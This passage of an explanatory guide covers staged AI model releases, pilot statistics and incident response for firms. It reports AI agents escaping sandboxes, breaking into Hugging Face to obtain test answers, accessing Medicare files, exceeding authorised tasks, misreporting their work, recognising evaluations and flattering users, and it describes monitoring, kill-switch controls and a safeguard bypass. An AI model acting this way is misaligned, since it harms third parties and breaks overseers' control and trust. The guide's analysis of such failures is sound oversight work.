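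| Everyone | All eligible accounts | Until the next model | The same rates, plus harms that take months to show | The same, so the old model has to stay available |

Random selection matters in the third row because the remaining accounts then show what would have happened without the new model. If volunteers went first, a rise in complaints could come from the model or from the harder work that volunteers bring to it. Even with random selection, a provider has to check about 3,800 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of noticing that the share of faulty answers has risen from 2% to 3%.

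A good stop rule leaves little to argue about when a problem occurs. For example, OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious monitoring alerts puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. OpenAI also built a control that, according to IT之家, stops a research workload's output within 35 seconds of the command.

Rules about release tend to be vaguer. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. Some room for judgment is reasonable when nobody has measured a danger before, but it also lets the people who would lose revenue from a delay decide that the condition has been met.

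### A customer organisation's stages

A law firm or software team should run its own staged rollout even after the provider has finished one, because the provider has not tested the assistant with that organization's documents, permissions and staff.

| Stage | Group and work | How long | Measurements | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial on past work | Three to five lawyers on closed matters, or a few developers on test repositories | Two to four weeks | Answers compared with the known result; attempts to reach anything outside the test | A serious error that the planned checks miss, or use of a credential nobody gave the agent |
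| Pilot group | 50 lawyers from several practice groups, or two software teams | One to three months | Errors that a second reader finds in a random sample; time spent checking | An error that reaches a client, a court or a live system: pause until someone can explain it |
| Wider use | One practice group or team at a time | Three to six months | The same checks on a smaller sample; monitoring alerts | An error rate clearly above the pilot's |
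| Wider permissions | Trained users, with one new permission at a time | A month for each | Proposed actions that users correct or reject | Any action without the required approval: withdraw that permission |

The organisation should not add users and permissions in the same week. If a firm gives its property lawyers access to the assistant on the day it lets the assistant manage data rooms, and outsiders then gain access to the wrong folder, the firm cannot easily tell whether the new users or the new permission caused the error.

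Closed matters make good test material because the firm knows how they ended. But if a court published its decision, the model may have been trained on it, and its memo will then look better than one it could write about a live dispute. Matters that settled in private are a fairer test. They are still confidential, since a lawyer's duty to a client continues after the matter closes, so the firm needs the same storage terms for the test as for live work.

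Providers now replace models faster than many firms can finish a pilot. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 generally on 9 July 2026, began releasing GPT-6 Astra 56 days later, and released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after that. A firm that started a three-month pilot with either of the first two would have seen its successor released before the pilot ended. The firm can keep a fixed set of closed matters with known answers and rerun it on every new version, a test that takes days. It should repeat the pilot, perhaps in a shorter form, if the results change noticeably or the new version can take actions the old one could not.

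### What a quiet pilot can prove

Suppose an assistant sends a document to the wrong client once in 20,000 sessions. A firm runs a pilot in which 50 lawyers each open 10 sessions a day for 20 working days, or 10,000 sessions in all. The pilot has a 39% chance of including at least one such error. If all 500 of the firm's lawyers used the assistant for the same period, the chance would rise to 99%, but the assistant would send an average of five documents to the wrong client.

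The firm can use the same arithmetic to bound the rate of a harm it has not yet seen. If a harm has probability *p* in each session, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* sessions without harm, the firm can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the true rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

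After 10,000 sessions without a harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is one in 3,333 sessions, six times the real rate in the example. At that rate, if 500 lawyers opened a total of 5,000 sessions a day, there would be three harms every two days. A firm could complete this pilot without incident and still be unable to rule out harms this frequent.

The last column below shows what happens if people notice only one harm in ten.

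| Lawyers, for 20 days | Sessions | Upper bound if nothing goes wrong | Chance of seeing a 1-in-20,000 harm | Chance if people notice one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 39% | 5% |
| 150 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 78% | 14% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 99% | 39% |

The firm can also use these numbers to choose a stop rule. It makes sense to pause after a single leak of client documents, even though this would interrupt 39% of 10,000-session pilots of an assistant that leaks only once in 20,000 sessions. For a milder fault, the firm might wait for three cases in 10,000 sessions. That rule would interrupt about 1% of pilots if the fault occurs once in 20,000 sessions, and about 88% if it occurs once in 2,000.

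A provider can enlarge the sample without exposing users to the new model by replaying old conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol rewrite the last answer in each, and used software to flag the new answers that broke its rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts, for example, that 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's answers would break the harassment policy. OpenAI tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the estimates with real use. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2, and the larger errors were mostly in the rarer categories.

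An error of that size is small enough to make the forecasts useful. But OpenAI replayed only conversations from ChatGPT users who let it use their data to improve its models, so the sample excludes any law firm that refuses. The method also rewrites only the last answer, so it can't show what a user would have done with that answer or what an agent would have done over the next hour.

### Early users and uncounted harms

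The rule of three assumes that the pilot's sessions resemble later ones, and they usually don't. Volunteers tend to like the technology, attend the training and try the assistant on work that suits it. A partner who starts using the assistant a year later because the firm requires it may do none of this.

Running more sessions also helps less if a fault depends on the kind of work. Suppose the assistant goes wrong only on tax questions, and five of the firm's 500 lawyers handle tax. A random group of 50 would include none of the five about 59% of the time, and no number of sessions with that group would reveal the problem. The firm should pick people from every practice group, including some who are busy or unenthusiastic.

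Providers' early groups are unrepresentative in a similar way. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, and Anthropic started Mythos Preview with a small group of selected organisations. Unlike a sole practitioner, such partners have security staff who read logs and report faults. Criminals mostly get access when everyone else does, so a partner stage with few incidents is little evidence of how much misuse will follow general release.

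The count also misses harms that appear late. If opposing counsel finds a misdescribed case after a 20-day pilot has ended, the pilot's records will still show a success.

The firm can partly correct for this by having a second lawyer check a random sample of documents against the sources, without knowing which ones the assistant helped with. If she finds no serious error in 300 documents that it helped to write, the rule of three puts the rate of serious errors below about 1%. To show that a harm occurs in fewer than one in 20,000 documents, she would have to read 60,000 without finding it, which would take 10,000 hours at ten minutes each. No firm will do that, so a successful pilot is never a good reason to stop checking citations in briefs. The firm should also keep a list of the pilot's documents and ask six months later which ones somebody had to correct.

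### GPT-2 and the first staged releases

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs, in stages in 2019. In February it published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics thought the danger was exaggerated and that withholding the model kept researchers from studying it. By August, two researchers from Brown University had published their own replica of the full-size model.

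GPT-2 was a set of files that anyone could download, so OpenAI could not withdraw a version after releasing it or see how people used it. OpenAI's statement about misuse depended largely on what it and its research partners could find in public. The stages mainly gave people time to prepare, and nobody can say how well they used that time. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can watch what happens at each stage and go back to an earlier one.

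### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

The clearest example of a staged rollout exposing a problem comes from OpenAI. In spring 2026, some of its staff were using an unreleased model designed to work unattended for very long periods. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that this limited use had exposed unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed.

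In one case, the model's instructions were to post its results only to Slack, but it got past its sandbox restrictions and also published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but others competing on the same benchmark had already seen the method, and several later record entries cite it. In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately.

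OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and gave users a better view of what a session had done. It also added a monitor that examines a whole session instead of single actions and can pause the session to alert the user. The team then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention for several weeks.

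Whether a case is low severity is a matter of judgment, though. In one of the missed cases, the model tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines for no good reason. In a law firm, the equivalent could be an attempt to open files across an information barrier. OpenAI also did not publish the number of sessions since the restart, so outsiders cannot work out what a few quiet weeks rule out.

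OpenAI wrote the account itself, but it is embarrassing to the company and the GitHub submission was public, so it is good evidence that limited use can reveal failures that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that limited use contains those failures, since the results left the company anyway. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the problem to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't aboard. Transformer adds that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and that no law had required the company to withdraw the model. California's law on internal use, the only one in force at the time, makes large developers describe how they manage the risk but sets no minimum standard.

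### GPT-5.6 Sol and the government's list

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the request of the US government. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that there were roughly 20 partners and that OpenAI had not named them. McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer." OpenAI released the model generally 13 days later, on 9 July.

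OpenAI said the preview would test whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do normal work, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-5.6*. Twenty customers can reveal filters that often disrupt normal work, but they are poorly placed to reveal faults that depend on a customer's own set-up. If a fault affects one customer in twenty, a group of 20 has a 36% chance of including no affected customers.

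The best-documented fault in GPT-5.6, found in testing, is that the models went beyond the user's intent in agentic coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though OpenAI described the rates as low. thezvi was discussing the problem in June, while he waited for access. OpenAI released the models anyway, with cyber safeguards on Sol that blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Users whose harmless requests were blocked could retry them on a weaker model. OpenAI staged customer access and also planned to relax the safeguards as it learned from real use.

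### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to Daybreak members on 3 September, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days". A stage that short can reveal only faults that appear within days. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that a model can be very good at achieving a goal and still act against what the person intended.

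On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model due in October, because of internal test results. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. The decision shows that a provider can hold back a flagship model on the basis of its own tests, before any customer has complained.

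OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reports that it opened to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers and to developers at once. Only the settings with fewer cybersecurity refusals were limited to a small approved group. For ordinary work, then, OpenAI skipped the partner stage and relied on tests and internal use.

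*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes passages from the system card in which OpenAI states that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model does what people intend) but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The faults may differ in kind or degree, but OpenAI has not published the bar that Jain mentioned, so outsiders can't check why one model failed and the other passed.

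GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was under evaluation. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in real work, so a good test score is less reassuring and it becomes more useful to monitor the model in use.

This matters to lawyers because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the model for legal work, and OpenAI offers a configuration of it called Astra for Law. OpenAI reports that the model's pass rate on a benchmark of legal assignments was more than double that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A firm should also test whether the assistant points out missing evidence in its memos. It could remove an important exhibit from each of twenty closed matters, ask the assistant for a memo on each, and count how many memos mention that the exhibit is missing.

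### Documented and assumed benefits

The best-documented benefit that providers claim for staged release is that internal use reveals failures that tests miss, though the evidence comes mainly from one model and one company's account. The GPT-6.1 decision also supports having a review that can block a release, although the evidence in that case came from tests, not from a small group of users.

Other benefits of staged release are plausible but unproven. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what the 20 customers found in GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether the 13 days prevented any harm. It is also unknown whether the extra time from GPT-2's staged release helped the public, because there is no way to observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February 2019. Starting with a small group directly exposes fewer people, but the long-running model's results reached strangers while only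 OpenAI's staff were using it.

### What staging costs

Every stage delays access for people who would have benefited. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases, and customers waited until mid-November for an upgrade planned for October. Delay also keeps a model from people who defend software against attacks. This matters most if the model is better at repairing software than attacking it, as OpenAI says GPT-5.6 is.

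If a law firm delays releasing an assistant, people may turn to personal chatbot accounts, which the 8am survey suggests are already common. A pilot that keeps 450 of 500 lawyers waiting for a year makes this more likely. The firm can reduce this risk by giving everyone a limited assistant for low-risk work early and staging only the riskier tasks and permissions.

Like access tiers, staged releases tend to favour large organisations while they last. Users on ChatGPT's free tier and cheapest paid plan did not get GPT-6 Astra even in the wider rollout. A two-week head start probably won't decide which law firm wins a client, but it matters more if the same organisations get each new model first.

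Competition encourages short stages, because a provider that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Bloomberg (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, though this doesn't show that the date influenced the decision. OpenAI did accept a delay with GPT-6.1 Astra while competing hard with Anthropic for business customers. Publishing a stop rule before a release would make such decisions easier to trust, since customers could see when the provider had departed from the rule under commercial pressure.

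When the government chooses the customers, the company's commercial interest has less influence on who gets access first. One argument for this is that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its own safety advisers. An executive order signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which federal officials can examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but officials were still working out the details when GPT-5.6 Sol came out. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection has some merit, because a firm left off an unpublished list can't tell why it was excluded or whom to ask.

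Officials also have their own interests. ABC News reports that the Trump administration had a contentious relationship with Anthropic, which had to stop selling Fable 5 that month. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for that action. He had reviewed Amazon's analysis of the model and found no risks beyond those of other public models. Officials could test a model before release and publish their reasons for any restriction without choosing its customers. They would still provide an outside check, and a law firm's access would no longer depend on being on a private list.

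## Responding when something goes wrong

Some faults will reach customers however carefully a provider releases a model. The people responding first identify and contain the problem, then preserve the evidence, notify those affected, correct the harm and change the safeguard that failed. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a similar plan by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which adds an earlier preparation stage in which a company decides what will trigger a response and writes down who does what. A small firm needs that stage as much as a provider does, so that its staff already know how to revoke a key if it is stolen.

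| Step | Model provider | Product company | Customer organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Searches for patterns across customers; reads outside reports | Looks for the same fault at several customers | Spots wrong work, unexpected actions and strange charges |
| Contain | Blocks accounts; withdraws or rolls back the model | Switches off a feature or returns users to an earlier version | Stops the agent, revokes its credentials and holds outgoing work |
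| Preserve evidence | Keeps the model version and whatever logs its contracts allow | Keeps settings, prompts and the documents the assistant retrieved | Keeps the output, the list of commands and the affected files |
| Notify | Tells customers, victims and regulators | Tells its customers and the provider | Tells clients, courts and insurers |
| Correct | Can seldom repair a customer's work | Finds other customers with the same fault | Corrects the filing or restores the data |
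| Change the safeguard | Adds tests, filters or training | Changes permissions and defaults | Changes access and checks |

The customer organisation usually has to act first, since only it can revoke its own logins or stop a letter from going out. Containing a problem can destroy evidence, for example if an engineer deletes the machine the agent was using. If harm is continuing, the engineer should disconnect the machine from the network and leave it intact.

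### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a site where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into its systems during an internal cybersecurity test, mostly to find the test's answers. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
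| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the compromised system offline, preserves its storage and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
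| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

OpenAI received an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and its staff correctly traced it to a test but let the test continue. The leaders who handled the 5 July outage did not understand the importance of messages another team had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. A responder who decides that an activity may continue should write down why, so that whoever handles the next alert can find the decision.

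On 5 July OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, and two days later it restarted the tests. The agents were back on the internet within a day. OpenAI had repaired the system without understanding what the agents were doing together, so a stop rule that required an explanation before a restart would have been stricter.

OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. It identified its agents as the attackers nine days after the first break-in. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later.

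OpenAI isolated the research model that had done most of the damage, delayed training runs, and paused research in which frontier models could execute code. Later it tightened the isolation of its test environments and expanded its monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity through the new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the same incident. An earlier alert also would not have helped if the person on call had again let the test run.

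OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The evidence about the missed June alert and OpenAI's response after 19 July therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. Its account is more credible because it is unflattering, but outsiders could not check the decisions that mattered most.

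### The Medicare files and late notice

On 18 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. Non-public files can be anything from internal manuals to patient records, so this doesn't establish that patients' privacy was breached.

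The two dates also don't show whether OpenAI was slow to detect the access or to report it. It may have known in June, or it may have found the access only in late summer, while searching old records. Either way, for twelve weeks the Australian government could not investigate what the agent had opened or warn anybody.

OpenAI has disclosed other incidents late or only under pressure. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public. Reuters had found that OpenAI officials knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

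On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such cases, along with six reports, the earliest about a case from October 2025. Any employee can now flag a case and ask for a public report, though technical staff decide whether to publish, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. That is a reasonable way to decide what the public needs to know, but the owner of a system that an agent has entered should always be told, even if OpenAI doesn't publish a report.

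California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet. OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

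### What OpenAI's 35-second control covers

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got limited access to the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the company resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

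On 18 November, OpenAI described the September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to IT之家, OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had shown that sandboxes alone cannot contain highly capable models. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access. It also requires a safety case, a documented argument that a model will behave as intended, with evidence gathered throughout training.

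The account also covers Control Room, the system behind the 35-second halt, which OpenAI had announced on 9 November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identification number. Whenever a job requests model output, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the software rejects the request. A halt can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent approvals to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room fails, it denies every request.

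OpenAI's *Control Room* makes clear that the 35 seconds start when somebody decides to intervene. In September, 18 minutes could have passed before a person began reading the alert. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped, or the number it stopped by mistake.

Control Room covers OpenAI's research computers. The 35-second figure doesn't apply to the systems that serve customers, which have a separate arrangement for taking down a model. OpenAI can withdraw a model from everyone, but it may not notice that one firm's agent is emailing the wrong people.

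Control Room also stops only the model's output. The research program that was using the model can keep running, as CIOL points out. Similarly, if an agent at a software company has started a script that deletes old records, the script would keep deleting them after the model stops. The company needs its own way to end the agent's session, kill any programs it started, revoke its credentials and disconnect its machine. It should rehearse and time these steps, ideally while the engineer who set up the agent is away.

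### Two models withdrawn after general release

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May, OpenAI said that some expert testers had found the new version slightly off before release. It released the update anyway because its other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. None of its release tests measured flattery.

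A rollback improves later answers but doesn't correct those already given. A lawyer who asked that weekend whether her argument was strong may have received too much encouragement, and the memo she wrote afterwards stayed in the file. Firms need the exact dates of a fault to find the work it affected. They also need to record when staff used the product, because between Friday and Tuesday ChatGPT users could have had the new model, the new model with changed instructions, or the old one.

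Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 for a different reason. It had received an order barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a statement that evening, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and that the letter did not give details of the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

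The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and obtained help finding software flaws. Anthropic says several weaker models could produce the same results. The company was defending its own product, but the claim is specific enough for others to test. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

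The restored product was slightly different because Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which by the company's own figures blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so a software team that had counted its fallbacks in the first three days after release would have needed a new count in July.

Anthropic also proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would consider how much the bypass adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale could make sudden suspensions less likely if governments also accept it. For now, customers of either company have to assume that a model can become unavailable suddenly,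 even outside business hours.

### Who must report an incident

| Rule | Who must report | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest AI models | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
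| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | Signatories that provide the most capable models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
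| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Any organisation that decides how personal data is used | Breaches of personal data, unless they are unlikely to put people at risk | The national data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| US lawyers' duty of candour (ABA Model Rule 3.3) | Lawyers | A false statement of material fact or law that they made to a court | The court | No fixed period |

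The first three rules bind only model developers, so a law firm, software team or product company that builds on someone else's model has no duty to report under them. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

Even for developers, the American laws cover little of what usually goes wrong. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths and injuries, along with harm from catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes these as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It would not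 cover an assistant inventing a legal case or deleting a customer database.

Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack counts in California, since nobody was hurt and it is debatable whether the agents' behaviour amounted to deception and how much it raised the risk of catastrophe. The EU code fits better because it names cyberattacks. A five-day period starting on 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents, would have ended on 25 July. But the code is mainly about models on the European market, and an unreleased model did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on general sale by then, played a smaller part.

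Australia learned about the Medicare files after 84 days, which is longer than any deadline in the table. That doesn't by itself show that OpenAI broke a rule, because the deadlines run from discovery and apply only to qualifying incidents. In its framework, OpenAI promises to report within the legal deadlines but sets no shorter ones, and says it will consider whether other outreach is advisable. Customers who want to hear sooner should put a deadline in the contract and define "incident" to include an agent acting without permission.

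### A law firm finds an invented case

At 9:00 a.m., an associate preparing for a hearing looks up a case cited in a brief that her firm filed eight days earlier. She can't find it there, in a second database, or in the records of the court that supposedly decided it. She doesn't ask the assistant whether the case exists, because a model that has made up a case may also wrongly confirm that it exists, as ChatGPT did in *Mata*. By 9:30 she has told the partner who signed the brief.

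The partner first holds every filing due that day that the assistant helped write. He then asks the firm's IT staff to save the filed brief, its drafts, the assistant's conversation, the name of the model and the list of checked cases. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the firm and the product company may hold the only copies.

At 10:30, two lawyers who did not work on the brief split the 30 authorities it cites and begin opening each one. Each authority takes ten minutes, so they finish at about 1:00 p.m. This check has to come before the correction, or the corrected brief may contain fake cases too. Here they find a second problem, a real decision that does not support the point the brief cites it for.

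At 1:15 p.m. the partner calls the firm's general counsel, who tells the insurer. He then calls the client, who should hear about the errors from the firm before they appear on the public record. He and the client decide whether the argument still stands without the two cases. At 3:00 he phones opposing counsel, and by 5:00 the firm files a short notice in which it identifies both errors, withdraws the statements that relied on them, discloses that it used AI and admits that nobody checked the cases properly. The firm shouldn't blame the software in the notice, because the lawyer who signed the brief is responsible for it. On Wednesday the firm files a corrected brief with the changes marked, after getting the court's permission if its rules require that.

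The firm has good reason to file a correction or withdrawal on the same day. Under Rule 11, an opponent who wants sanctions must serve the motion on the firm and then wait 21 days before filing it with the court, which gives the firm time to withdraw or correct the paper. The firm has no such protection if the judge raises the problem herself. In *Mata*, the court also held it against the lawyers that they stood by the fabricated cases.

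On Wednesday the firm checks other briefs written with the same version of the assistant, starting with those awaiting a decision. It sends the product company the question and the false answer, with the client's details removed, and asks whether other firms have seen the same fault. The product company can test its search system and report the problem to the model provider, which may have no contract with the firm.

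The firm still has to find out why its check failed. If nobody filled in the list of cases, the firm can withhold the court filing login until the list is complete. If somebody initialled a case without opening it, a new form won't help, so the partner has to talk to that person and probably ask how much time they had.

### A coding agent exposes a key

The company from the earlier example, which makes appointment software for clinics, also keeps a public repository of sample code. At 2:00 p.m. on a Thursday, an agent adds a file to it that contains a key to the company's cloud storage. A scanner that looks for passwords sends an alert at 2:20.

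The engineer on call revokes the key at 2:22. Deleting the file would not be enough, because the repository's history keeps it and somebody may already have a copy. Other people's agents may also find the key. ITPro describes a case in which an OpenAI model asked for earnings figures searched for exposed keys and used them without permission. If revoking the key would stop clinics from taking bookings, the engineer can create a replacement first, but only if that takes a minute or two, because a short interruption to bookings does less harm than a stranger reading patient records.

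At 2:25 she ends the agent's session, stops the programs it started and revokes its own login. She saves a copy of its sandbox and command log before anyone cleans up. She then spends an hour reading the storage service's log for the 22 minutes in which the key worked, looking for downloads from unfamiliar addresses and for new accounts that an intruder could use later. If logging was off, the company has to assume that someone copied everything the key could open.

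At 3:30 the company decides whom to tell. If the log shows only its own programs, an internal record is enough. If a stranger downloaded appointment records from clinics in the EU, the company must tell those clinics without undue delay. The clinics decide how their patients' data is used, so they have the duty to report to the authority, and their 72 hours to do so generally start when the company informs them. The company shouldn't wait for an exact count of affected patients, because it can send the number later.

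By 5:00 the engineer has issued a new key that can read only one folder and replaced every other credential the agent could have seen. The next morning, the team finds that the agent copied a settings file to make the sample code work. They move the passwords out of that file and install a scanner that blocks changes like this before they leave the developer's machine. Before restarting the agent, they put a fake key in a test repository and ask the agent to publish it.

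If the agent had exposed the company's API key for the model, the engineer should also have called the provider, which could tell her what requests a thief had made. At the rate of the theft described earlier, 22 minutes of use would cost about $44,000.

### When the model disappears mid-task

Suppose a firm's assistant, running on Fable 5, had summarised 120 of 200 leases when Anthropic suspended the model on a Friday in June, and the client wanted the results on Monday. The firm would need to save the 120 summaries and their prompts at once, because nobody could run Fable again for 19 days to find out why it had described a clause in a certain way.

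The firm can then give the remaining 80 leases to another already approved model. That model should also summarise about 20 of the leases that Fable finished, and a lawyer should read any whose two summaries conflict. The final report should show which model wrote each summary. Without an approved substitute, lawyers would have to read the 80 leases themselves. At 15 minutes each, that would take 20 hours, or a weekend for two people.

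A half-finished change to a program is riskier than a half-finished stack of summaries, because the finished part may not work without the rest. The team should go back to the last saved version that passed its tests and give the new model a written list of the remaining steps, so that it doesn't have to infer the old model's plan. If the agent was testing a database change on a copy, as the earlier table requires, the team can delete the copy and start again.

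Some products switch to another model automatically when the first is unavailable. This is convenient for drafting emails, but for a brief or a database change, the customer organisation should set the product to stop and alert someone. The organisation may have estimated error rates and set permissions from tests of the original model.

A substitute model from the same provider would have been enough in June, since Anthropic's other models kept working. A substitute from a different provider also protects against an order or outage that affects all of the first provider's models, but the firm has to vet a second vendor and keep its tests current. Work under a protective order like the one in *Morgan* also needs a substitute with acceptable storage terms, which are hard to negotiate at short notice.
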